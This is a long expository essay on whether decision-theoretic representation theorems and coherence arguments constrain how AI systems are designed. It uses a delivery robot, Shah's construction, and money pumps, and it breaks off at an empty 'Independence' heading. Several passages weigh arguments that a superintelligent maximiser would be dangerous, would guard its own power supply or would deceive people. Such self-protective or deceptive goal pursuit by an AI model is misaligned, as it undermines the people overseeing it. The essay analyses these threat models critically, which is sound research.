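# Do representation theorems constrain the design of AI systems, or only redescribe them?

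## What a representation theorem says, and what it leaves open

A representation theorem is a proof that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if they can be described as maximising a function of a certain form. The best-known one comes from economics, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, it chooses as though it had assigned a number to every outcome and always took the gamble with the highest average. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, has several such theorems, and related results cover groups of people and machines that learn from rewards.

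People who work on AI often cite these theorems as a reason to expect a capable system to have a utility function, or as a reason to give it one. In a typical summary, Abram Demski, who writes on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), says that preferences meeting the four conditions must be representable by maximum-expectation decision making. He then restates this as the claim that rational decision making is best-average-case decision making. The restatement goes a little further than the theorem. The theorem shows that the agent's preferences can be described this way, which need not reveal how the agent decides. This leaves open whether an engineer who learns that her system "can be represented as" maximising a utility function has learned anything she could use.

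### The vocabulary

A preference relation records, for each pair of options, whether the agent regards one as at least as good as the other. If the agent regards each as at least as good as the other, it is indifferent between them. An outcome is one of the things that could happen. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a final outcome as a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. The outcome domain is the set of things the preferences are about. Whoever builds the model has to choose this domain, which might contain states of the world at the end of a day, entire sequences of events, or lotteries over either.

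Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, called the reward. The agent receives a reward at each step, and its task is to make the expected total large. Utility, by contrast, is assigned to an outcome as a whole. A history is the full sequence of the agent's observations and actions up to a given time. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, after every history.

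*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats histories as the outcomes. A policy placed in an environment gives each possible history a probability, which makes it a lottery over histories, so ranking policies amounts to ranking lotteries. The paper also distinguishes an agent's own goals from those of a designer who wants a separate agent to pursue them. This distinction matters when someone says that "the preferences" satisfy some axiom, because a utility function for the designer's preferences is a target to build towards, while one for the machine's preferences describes a machine that already exists.

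### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, discussed numerical utility in the opening chapter, but the first edition of 1944 left out the proof. They had promised to publish it in a journal and then, as the preface to the second edition explains, von Neumann and Morgenstern found it more convenient to add it as an appendix. The theorem concerns an agent with preferences over all the lotteries on some finite set of outcomes. Its axioms are these:

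- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: for any A, B and C, and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A is at least as good as B if and only if a mixture giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as a mixture giving B with probability p and C otherwise.
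- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a mixture giving A with probability p and C otherwise.

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to be unable to compare them. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the difference with a shopper who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana and someone who has no way to compare justice and mercy. How much the axiom demands depends on what "preference" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preferences are just choices, completeness holds automatically, because the agent has to choose something. If they are judgements about what is better, the axiom is open to doubt, since it is not obvious that a rational agent must be able to rank two more people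 learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with cyclical preferences worse off by its own standards. Independence rests on a different intuition, that whatever two gambles have in common shouldn't affect how we compare them. Some statements of independence give only the forward half, from the plain options to the mixtures, which isn't enough to guarantee a utility function. Suppose an agent faces one good outcome and one bad one, and finds any chance of the good one just as satisfactory as certainty. It satisfies the forward half and the other three axioms, but no utility function fits it, because any function that puts good above bad must also put certainty of the good outcome above a coin flip between the two. The backward half excludes this agent.

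Continuity rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than the others. Many people feel that they would not accept any chance of death, however small, for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, and so would accept a small chance of death for $10.

By the theorem, the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning each outcome a real number (its utility), such that the agent finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

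It is easy to show that an agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive because numbers are ordered, and they satisfy independence and continuity because expected utility is an average weighted by the lottery's probabilities. The converse, that any preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by expected utility, is surprising, and a small case shows how it works.

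### A worked example

An imaginary delivery robot ranks three outcomes from best to worst: the parcel arrives today, it arrives tomorrow, or it gets lost. We give "today" the number 1 and "lost" the number 0. These numbers are arbitrary and only set the scale.

By continuity, the robot finds some gamble between "today" and "lost" exactly as good as "tomorrow" for certain. Suppose that gamble gives a 70% chance of "today". Then "tomorrow" gets 0.7, since the gamble averages 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

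The robot now faces two routes that it has never compared. The slow road gives an 80% chance of "tomorrow" and a 20% chance of "lost", for an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The shortcut gives an even chance of "today" or "lost", for an expected utility of 0.5, so the robot must prefer the slow road.

The same conclusion follows without any utilities. The robot is indifferent between "tomorrow" and the 70/30 gamble, so by independence we can replace "tomorrow" on the slow road with that gamble. The slow road then gives an 80% chance of a 70% chance of "today", which is a 56% chance of "today" and a 44% chance of "lost" on the standard assumption that chances of chances multiply. The shortcut gives only a 50% chance of "today". The two gambles differ only in 6% of the probability, where the slow road gives "today" and the shortcut gives "lost". The robot prefers "today" to "lost", so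 by independence it prefers the 56% gamble to the shortcut. By transitivity, it also prefers the original slow road to the shortcut.

So 0.56 is the probability of same-day delivery that the robot would accept in exchange for the slow road. The robot's judgements came first, so the utilities did not cause the preference but are a compact record of those judgements.

This record is still useful because the 70% judgement alone settles every choice between lotteries on these outcomes, including one the robot had never faced. A robot that kept its 70% judgement but took the shortcut anyway would break one of the axioms, and no assignment of numbers to "today", "tomorrow" and "lost" could describe its preferences.

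### How much the numbers mean

The utilities are unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that the only allowed changes are multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each. If "lost" is set to 1 and "today" to 5, "tomorrow" must be 3.8. The slow road then scores 3.24 and the shortcut 3, so the ranking is unchanged. Every such change also preserves the ratios between differences in utility. For this robot, the step from "lost" to "tomorrow" is always 7/3 times as large as the step from "tomorrow" to "today".

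If we know only the order of some sure outcomes, any numbers in that order represent it equally well, so their averages are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two coin flips, one between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, the other between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second flip now has the higher average, 5 against 3. Preferences over lotteries determine the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers.

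But even these utilities have no natural zero, so a utility of 0 does not mean that an outcome is worthless. They also have no common unit across agents, so the theorem allows two robots with identical preferences to differ enormously in how much is at stake for them.

The utilities also don't show how the agent decides. An encyclopedia article, also called *Decision Theory*, makes this point about people: expected utility is a standard for assessing the results of decision procedures, not itself a procedure, so a rational agent need not have the concept. In the robot's case, we can replace each utility u with 2 to the power u, so that "lost" becomes 1, "today" becomes 2 and "tomorrow" becomes about 1.62. Then, instead of averaging, we raise each number to the power of its probability and multiply the results. The slow road scores about 1.47 and the shortcut about 1.41, and every pair of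 lotteries keeps its original order. The robot's preferences are therefore equally consistent with maximising an average and maximising a product.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that a different functional form might match an agent's psychology better, but suggest that inference to the best explanation favours the expected-utility form as the one that uncovers the beliefs and desires behind the preferences. This may be a good argument, but it is about explanation and does not follow from the theorem.

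Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem starts without given probabilities. Its options are acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. From preferences over acts that satisfy his axioms, Savage derived a utility function and a unique probability function that represents the agent's beliefs. The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, which Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, uses preferences over propositions, including propositions about what the agent itself does. It generally fixes the probabilities and utilities less tightly than Savage's theorem does.

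### Three things a theorem can do

Sometimes a representation theorem only redescribes behaviour as maximisation, and could have redescribed any other behaviour just as well. A theorem may also exclude some behaviour, which has no representation of the stated form. Learning that a system has such a representation then tells us something about the system. A theorem may also provide a method for turning preferences into a function that someone can write down and use. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can do any of these, depending on how one applies it.

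The standard example of exclusion is a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version uses a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is between a gamble that pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and one that pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing otherwise. Many of the same people choose the gamble on $2,500. No utility function over amounts of money allows both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice requires 0.34 times the utility of $2,400 to exceed 0.33 times the utility of $2,500, and the second requires the opposite.

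But the exclusion depends on the outcomes being amounts of money. If getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 counts as a different outcome from merely getting nothing, because it comes with regret, the two outcomes can have different utilities and the contradiction disappears. This seems a fair description of a person who really does feel regret. But the same move is always available, and *Money-Pump Arguments* observes that if there are no limits on how finely one may divide outcomes, any sequence of choices is compatible with the axioms. Gustafsson therefore proposes treating two outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Others would rather treat the theory as a way of organising a description of someone's beliefs and desires, and accept that no one could fail to satisfy it. Both positions are coherent, but only Gustafsson's allows the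 axioms to rule anything out, and it does so by adding a premise about outcomes to the four axioms.

A further difficulty with machines is that the theorem takes preferences as its input, but an engineer can observe only behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) stress that behaviour reveals preferences only to someone who already knows the agent's beliefs, and that beliefs are equally hard to infer without knowing what the agent values. They show that if the observer may freely choose both the goal and the supposed environment, every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some such pair. A representation that is available for every possible behaviour is trivial, because it doesn't rule any behaviour out.

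Construction is less exposed to this worry, because the person using it usually knows whose preferences they are working with and what those preferences are about. The delivery example can also be used as a procedure. With ten outcomes, a designer who can name the best and the worst needs eight more judgements, one break-even probability for each outcome in between, to rank every lottery over all ten. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about how preferences behave when the same step comes before two different histories, and give an efficient algorithm that turns preferences satisfying all five into a reward function. These methods can't make the designer's judgements satisfy the axioms.

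A theorem has design force when accepting it should change which system someone builds, trains or trusts. Pure redescription has none, because it applies equally to any system. Exclusion has some, provided the engineer fixed the outcome domain before looking at the behaviour and might otherwise have built the excluded systems. Construction has some if she wants a machine to act on the preferences that go into it. The same question applies to the theorems about groups and about reward, which have different axioms and accompanying assumptions.

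## Why every policy maximises some utility function

McGregor and colleagues let an observer invent both a machine's goal and its environment, so any deterministic policy can be made the best one. If the outcomes are whole histories, the observer can keep the real environment and invent only the goal, however foolish the policy is.

The best-known version comes from Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, who argued in 2018 that every system, including harmless ones, maximises expected utility for some utility function, so this can't be what makes a system dangerous. He was responding to a popular argument that a superintelligent system would avoid needless losses, so it would satisfy the axioms and maximise expected utility, and that expected-utility maximisers are dangerous. Shah still thought people were likely to build systems that pursue goals, but for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

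### Shah's construction

Take any deterministic policy. After each history h it names one action. Now define the utility of taking action a after history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The utility of a run is the sum of the utilities of its steps. In a run of ten steps, the policy scores 1 at every step for a total of 10, which is the maximum. An agent that departs from the policy even once scores at most 9. Chance events in the environment make no difference, because the policy scores 10 whatever the agent observes.

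If runs can differ in length, the sum can be higher for a robot that departs from the policy. Suppose the policy switches a robot off at step 3, for a total of 3. A robot that stays on loses the point for step 3, but can then follow the policy for seven more steps and finish with 9. Giving no points after the first departure fixes this, because the robot that stays on then finishes with 2. A simpler version gives 1 to every complete history in which all the actions match the policy, and 0 to every other history. This is a utility function over outcomes, of the kind in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

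Shah applied the idea to a robot that twitches at random. A random policy doesn't specify a single action, so the formula doesn't fit it directly. One option is to wait until the twitches have been generated and then assign utility 1 to exactly those. Another is to assign 1 to every action that the policy takes with some probability. The robot's behaviour is then optimal, but so is anything else it might have done. No utility function over histories can make a random policy the only best one, because the random policy's expected utility is an average over the deterministic policies it mixes, and an average can't exceed the best of them.

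Shah's robot differs from a clever robot that wants to twitch as much as possible, which might guard its power supply and could be dangerous. Shah's robot does not guard anything, and if it breaks down, it stops twitching. The utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to its breaking down at that exact moment.

Even a robot whose utility function rewards twitching may still have no reason to guard its future twitches. Suppose it earns 1 for twitching at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/9 at the third and so on. All the twitches after a given step are together worth half as much as the twitch at that step, so the robot never gives up one twitch to secure later ones. This assumes that twitching is always possible and takes up the whole step. A real robot with this utility function and a jammed motor would have a reason to get the motor repaired.

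None of these functions helps us predict what the robot will do, because we have to know its policy before we can write the function down. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, compares this kind of explanation to the theory that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

The construction is also relevant to a common warning that an AI system with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. If a utility function assigns each history either 1 or 0, it could be slightly wrong by assigning 1 to one history in which somebody stubs a toe. Shah replies that the warning applies to functions that get some broad concept wrong, such as whether people care if their experiences are real. Such functions are a small and unusual part of all utility functions over histories.

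### Why the lottery axioms don't help

Independence and continuity are both about mixtures. In a deterministic world, an agent that knows what its actions lead to never has to choose between mixtures, so only completeness and transitivity can constrain its choices. Even these don't constrain them much, because the agent lives through only one history, and we can rank that history first and order the others however we like.

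Independence still doesn't constrain the agent's choices when chance is added. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) treats outcomes as histories of actions and observations, and notes that two different actions then can't lead to the same outcome, because each history records which action the agent took. Independence applies to lotteries that share a component, but the lotteries the agent actually chooses between share none.

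In the Allais choices, counting regret as part of the outcome removed the contradiction. Treating whole histories as outcomes removes it even for a person who feels no regret, because winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 is a different history from winning nothing after choosing between two long shots.

Hibbard concludes that a designer who is willing to derive preferences over lotteries from preferences over histories needs only completeness and transitivity. She can number the histories in order of preference and rank lotteries by their averages, which automatically satisfies the other two axioms. This is correct, but she must then choose the numbers herself, whereas the axioms would otherwise have constrained them. Any numbers in the right order represent her ranking of histories, but different numbers can lead to different decisions under uncertainty.

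Independence still restricts hypothetical preferences. An agent that satisfies it can't strictly prefer a coin flip between two histories to each of them. But if we see the agent flip a coin, we can't tell whether it strictly preferred the flip or was indifferent.

### How finely to divide outcomes

Philosophers had run into the same problem with people. John Broome described a man called Maurice in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, and Mamou (2018) examines the case at length in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences form a cycle, so they seem to violate transitivity.

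Maurice can defend his preferences by saying that staying at home looks cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. There are then four outcomes, which he ranks without a cycle, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering. Most of us would probably accept this defence. But anyone with cyclic preferences can redescribe the outcomes in a similar way, and if we always allow it, transitivity excludes nothing. Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

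Broome proposed two limits. We might count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we might allow any distinction at all, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes unless the difference makes a preference rational. The first proposal is close to Gustafsson's rule for telling outcomes apart. Either limit makes transitivity a real constraint again, but someone has to decide which differences are worth caring about. Broome thought this refuted the moderate Humean view that rationality requires our preferences to be consistent, but that no preference is irrational by itself.

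James Dreier tried to defend the Humean in his 1996 paper "Rational Preference". He agreed that behaviour can't reveal intransitive preferences, because the options on two occasions always differ at least in their timing and in what else was available. He proposed asking people what they prefer instead. If Maurice doesn't care what he turned down, his cycle is irrational. If he does care, he should be able to say that he prefers home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering. Maurice can only imagine that choice, because anyone who stays at home when offered mountaineering is at home instead of mountaineering, not instead of visiting Rome.

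Mamou replies with the example of Mauricette, whose preferences form the same cycle for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails the test because she would rather ski than stay at home whatever she had turned down. Dreier could extend his test to every preference that depends on the alternatives, but then people would have to make many more comparisons before anyone could call them rational. In Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that the description of a choice contains everything the agent finds relevant, and offers no way to judge whether the description is a good one.

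This is less of a problem for a designer writing down her own preferences than for someone studying a twitching robot, because the designer knows whether she cares which options the machine turned down, while the observer has no one to ask.

### A representation for every decision rule

The constructions so far use ordinary probabilities and numerical utilities, but Chu and Halpern's *Great Expectations. Part I* requires neither. In their "generalised expected utility", an event might be "very likely" and an outcome "terrible", with no numbers attached. The modeller chooses one operation to replace multiplication, which combines beliefs with tastes, and another to replace addition, which combines the results. She also chooses which totals count as at least as good as which others. Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation over acts, even an incomplete or intransitive one, has a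 representation of this kind.

A decision rule gives a preference relation for any tastes and beliefs one might feed into it, not just one relation. Many rules also have generalised representations, and Chu and Halpern report that almost every rule does if the representation only has to preserve the order of the tastes and beliefs, not their size.

Chu and Halpern anticipate the complaint that a theory this general offers no guidance, and call the generality "a feature, not a bug". They wanted a common framework for stating different rules, to which people could add only the constraints they chose. They show, for example, that each of Savage's axioms corresponds to a particular condition on the beliefs, tastes and operations. They have software designers in mind, because a set of probability estimates may represent a program's information better than a single estimate, and the program's user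 may describe her tastes in words.

One of their examples uses pairs of probabilities, and we can adapt it to the delivery robot. Suppose one forecast gives a 90% chance of a dry road and another gives 40%. The shortcut has utility 1 if the road is dry and 0 if it is wet, so its expected utility is 0.9 by the first forecast and 0.4 by the second. The slow road has utility 0.6 in any weather. If one route counts as better only when both forecasts favour it, the robot can't rank the two. If the robot instead compares each route's lower expected utility, it takes the slow road, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. With the same beliefs and utilities, changing only the comparison turns a rule that can leave routes unranked into one that always gives an answer.

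The general theorem gives an engineer no reason to choose either version, but she can use the list of parts she may change and the results about what each condition on them implies.

### What transitivity excludes when the outcomes stay fixed

Counting the possible patterns of choice shows how much depends on the outcome domain. Suppose an agent makes one strict choice from every pair of n outcomes. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs and two possible choices for each, which gives 2^(n(n−1)/2) patterns. Of these, n! (n factorial) are transitive, because each transitive pattern is a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst.

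| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | about 3.6 million | about 1 in 10 million |

With three outcomes, an agent fails the test only if its pairwise choices form one of the two possible cycles, so passing means little. Passing means more with ten outcomes, because an agent that tossed a coin for each pair would almost certainly fail.

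Now suppose that each occasion of choice creates new outcomes, as Maurice's defence suggests. The 45 choices then involve 90 outcomes, each appearing only once. We can rank all the chosen outcomes above all the rejected ones, so all 35 trillion patterns satisfy the axiom. The axiom is the same in both cases, so it excludes patterns only when combined with a premise about which outcomes count as the same.

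The count also depends on the choices being strict. If an agent may choose either way when it is indifferent, an agent that is indifferent between everything could produce any pattern of choices.

### Utility over the final state

One way to fix the outcomes is to say that only the end result matters. Wentworth and Lorell (2024) do this in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which studies a deterministic world with a fixed number of steps. At each step the agent's action depends only on the time and the current state, and the action and current state determine the next state. Utility depends only on the final state. If all final states are equally good, every policy is optimal, so they set that case aside as trivial.

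Some policies are then optimal for no utility function except the trivial one. One example is a policy of always staying put when there are three rooms with doors between each pair. An agent that starts in the first room could finish in any of the three but finishes in the first, so if the policy is optimal, the first room must be at least as good as the others. The same reasoning applies to the other two rooms, so all three must be equally good. Staying put is therefore optimal only for an agent with no preference about where it ends up.

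The general proof works backwards from the final states. A state's value is the highest value among the states the agent can reach at the next step, and a policy is optimal if and only if it always moves to a state with that value. Suppose an agent can go to either room A or room B from both the front door and the side door, and it goes to A from the front and to B from the side. The policy is optimal only if A and B have equal value. If the policy leads from A and B to two different final states, those final states must also have equal utility. Each inconsistency of this kind adds an equation between final states. A policy fits only the trivial utility function exactly when its equations link all the final states.

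The theorem does rule out some policies, and it doesn't need a trader to exploit the agent. It also extends to agents that are only nearly optimal, because an inconsistency then shows that two values are close, though not necessarily equal. But the theorem assumes that the agent receives no reward before the final step. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if we may choose rewards at earlier steps, any policy is optimal for some nontrivial rewards, since we can reward the agent so much for each step that nothing later matters. The twitching robot then counts as optimal again. They conclude that a system that looks incoherent about the distant future can be a utility maximiser only if it cares mostly about the near future.

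Different doors must also lead to the same room. If the description of room A includes the door the agent used, "A by the front door" and "A by the side door" are different states, and no two paths ever meet. Each path then ends in its own final state, and we can say the agent wanted to reach exactly that state.

A commenter on the post raised a different objection, that a utility maximiser from this restricted class may well be alarming, but we still need an argument that a superintelligence would belong to the class. The reply was that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans has to behave approximately like a maximiser of something far away from it. This seems right about systems that make such plans. Whether training produces them is a separate question, though Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that there is pressure in that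 direction.

The restriction has two drawbacks. First, Wentworth and Lorell say that their proof breaks down completely if the agent is uncertain about the current state, as almost any real machine is. Second, some ordinary goals are not about final states. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The world in the last year may contain no reliable record of whether this happened. Shah suggested to Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a whole piece, and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. In reinforcement learning, such goals need rewards that depend on the history.

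### One run or the whole policy

Shah's construction already assumes that we know an agent's complete policy, including the actions that would follow histories that never occur. So when outcomes are histories, no amount of information about what the twitching robot, or any other agent, would have done in other circumstances can show that it doesn't maximise some utility function.

When outcomes are final states, the agent that always stays put looks inconsistent only because we know what it does from all three rooms. If we watch it only once, starting in the first room, it may simply like it there. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes this point about any single history of behaviour, since the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

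To find a violation, we need both a restricted outcome domain and evidence about what the agent would do from more than one starting point. An engineer who can restart her system from any state can get this evidence, but someone who only reads about the system's behaviour in the news can't.

### Short descriptions

Fernandez restricts the utility functions rather than the outcome domain. He agrees that the twitching robot maximises something, but asks whether that is a good way to describe it. One program that predicts the robot just prints "twitch" over and over. Another contains a model of the world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and picks the movement that scores highest on a utility function favouring whatever the robot does. The second program is longer and predicts no better. Fernandez proposes calling a system goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts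 its behaviour models it as an expected-utility maximiser.

A chess program shows a related advantage. We could predict its next move by working through its code on paper, but it is much quicker to ask what we would do if we wanted to win.

Requiring a short description does exclude many policies. Consider a machine that receives one of two signals at each step. After 300 steps there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of signals, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no one could build a machine that looks up an arbitrary action for each sequence. Any policy we can build has a shorter description than such a table. But random twitching has one too, so a short description of the policy isn't enough. Fernandez needs the shortest description to be the one that goes through a utility function.

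Changing the programming language changes Fernandez's measure by at most a constant that is the same for every system, but that constant may be large. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program in any language. Shah's more practical worry was that many people without technical training, including some of his relatives, understand a laptop best by imagining that it wants something, yet they needn't fear that it will take over the world. This counts against another version of Fernandez's proposal, on which a system seems goal-directed to you if treating it as a maximiser is your best way of predicting it. It counts less against the shortest-program measure, which doesn't depend on what the observer knows.

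Another commenter asked what a safety engineer would gain. To learn whether a maximiser is the best model of a proposed system, she would have to work out how the system behaves and compare that with how various maximisers behave. By then she could probably check directly whether the system deceives people.

### Ngo's objection

Ngo argued that the difficulty is with the word "coherent". The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's hypothetical preferences at one moment, between lotteries with known probabilities. People who predict that advanced AI will be coherent are talking about what a system does over time with imperfect information. He says nobody has a definition of coherence in this sense that is both clear and demanding.

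Ngo tried two definitions of coherence, one based on preferences over states and the other on preferences over whole trajectories. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If its preferences are over states, it is incoherent, because it has spent $150 to get back to where it began. If they are over trajectories, it may just prefer to make the round trip. Every sequence of actions is coherent under the second definition, so Ngo rejects it as a way of judging behaviour.

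The definition in terms of states rules out the thousand-year book, but it is also weak. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything and still meet the definition. We could forbid too much indifference, but then we have to say how much is too much. An agent with imperfect information only has to do what is best given its beliefs, and some strange set of beliefs will justify any finite list of actions. The traveller also doesn't really return to the same state, since it is a little older and remembers the trip. Ngo thinks that once we have excluded strange beliefs, excessive indifference and distinctions that people find unimportant, we are relying on vague ideas to which the mathematics no longer applies. He would rather discuss whether a system is goal-directed and admit that this is a matter of judgement.

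One reader suggested grouping histories by the properties that some optimising process, such as a person or a training procedure, might optimise for. No such process optimises for one random sequence of robot twitches over another, so both sequences belong to the same group, and no utility function over groups can single out the one that occurred. This blocks Shah's construction in its original form, although the robot still maximises a function that assigns the whole group the highest utility. Ngo answered that the argument would then rest on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence would add little to it.

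Ngo's objection is strong against anyone who wants to predict the behaviour of unknown future systems from the axioms alone. It is weaker when someone has already specified the outcomes. A company that lists ten delivery outcomes and tests its robot on all 45 pairs has a clear behavioural definition of coherence for those outcomes, as long as it is willing to ignore the time of day and whatever the robot remembers from earlier tests.

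## Whether avoiding losses forces an agent to maximise expected utility

Suppose the company's tests show that its robot prefers one delivery outcome to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Someone might reply that a much more capable robot wouldn't have such preferences, because they would cost it things it wants. This is the idea behind the coherence argument. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave an early version in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, defended the idea in his 2019 essay "Coherent Decisions Imply Consistent Utilities". It has two premises and a conclusion:

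1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will be representable as maximising expected utility.

A strategy is dominated if some other available strategy is better in at least one way the agent cares about and worse in none. The standard example is paying for something you could have kept for free. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, takes the conclusion to be only that systems that avoid dominated strategies will act as if they maximised expected utility, which is enough for predicting their behaviour.

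### Is the first premise a theorem?

People often describe the first premise as a mathematical result. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, objected in 2023 that no theorem states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems connect axioms to utility functions, but they aren't about trades or losses. Dutch book theorems show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability is vulnerable to a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but they don't restrict what the agent prefers.

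The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, comes closest. Suppose the delivery robot doesn't know whether the road is dry or wet. As before, the shortcut has utility 1 if the road is dry and 0 if it is wet, and the slow road has utility 0.6 either way. A third route, over a bridge, has utility 0.7 if the road is dry and 0.1 if it is wet. Neither of the other routes is better than the bridge in both conditions. But if the robot tosses a coin between the shortcut and the slow road, it averages 0.8 when the road is dry and 0.3 when it is wet, so taking the bridge is a dominated strategy.

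The bridge also never maximises expected utility. The slow road is best if the probability of a dry road is below 0.6, and the shortcut is best if it is above 0.6. This is an instance of Wald's theorem, by which a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances.

This theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it supplies only the probabilities. We had to add the utilities ourselves, which meant assuming that the robot could compare any two results. Thornley objects that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences, which are a large part of what the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

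Yudkowsky replied that money pumps can fill the gap. An agent with cyclic preferences will pay a penny for each trade around the cycle and finish where it began. If an agent can't compare two goods, an exploiter can swap them in whichever direction is profitable, and the agent has no reason to object. Yudkowsky concluded that these two pumps, combined with Wald's theorem, give us a coherence theorem. Thornley answered that the first pump rules out only cycles, which is less than transitivity requires, and that an agent can escape the second without acting against any of its preferences.

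Some of this dispute is about words. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objects that the theorems Thornley discusses are real and clearly concern a kind of coherence, and adds that completeness seems a reasonable assumption. Thornley can grant the first point, because the coherence argument still depends on a theorem with the right premises. Any argument becomes a theorem if we write all its assumptions into the statement. The important question is whether a capable machine would satisfy those assumptions, and answering it requires examining the money pumps.

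### Transitivity

*Money-Pump Arguments* goes through the axioms one at a time. Gustafsson requires the agent to know in advance every offer it will receive, because losing money to someone who knows more than you isn't a sign of irrationality. This rules out the simplest pumps.

Suppose the robot prefers a morning slot at the charging station to a noon slot, noon to evening, and evening to morning. It holds the morning slot and is offered three trades in turn: morning for evening, evening for noon, and noon plus one credit for morning. A robot that considers each offer separately accepts all three, and so pays a credit for the slot it already had. But a robot that looks ahead sees that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with the morning slot and one credit less. It would rather have the evening slot, so it accepts the first offer and declines the second.

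Gustafsson's exploiter asks for the money first. He offers to go away for one credit. If the robot refuses, he offers noon for morning, and if it refuses that, he offers evening for morning. The deal ends as soon as the robot accepts anything. The robot works backwards:

- It would accept the last offer, because it prefers evening to morning.
- Refusing the second offer therefore means getting the evening slot, and it prefers noon, so it would accept the second offer.
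- Refusing the first offer therefore means getting the noon slot, and it prefers the morning slot even at a cost of one credit.

So the robot pays, although it could have kept the morning slot for free by refusing all three offers. The argument assumes that the robot would give up at least some small amount to get a slot it prefers.

Transitivity also excludes some preferences that don't form a cycle. The robot might prefer morning to noon and noon to evening, but be indifferent between evening and morning. Gustafsson makes the morning slot slightly worse, say by cutting a minute from it. The robot still prefers the shortened morning slot to noon, but it now prefers evening to the shortened slot, because a small loss breaks an exact tie. These preferences form a cycle, so the same pump works.

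The claim that a small loss breaks a tie is a special case of transitivity, so Gustafsson gives a second argument, based on gambles, that doesn't use that claim. Both arguments assume completeness. If the robot can't compare morning with evening, the two aren't tied, so the claim about ties doesn't apply to them.

### Independence

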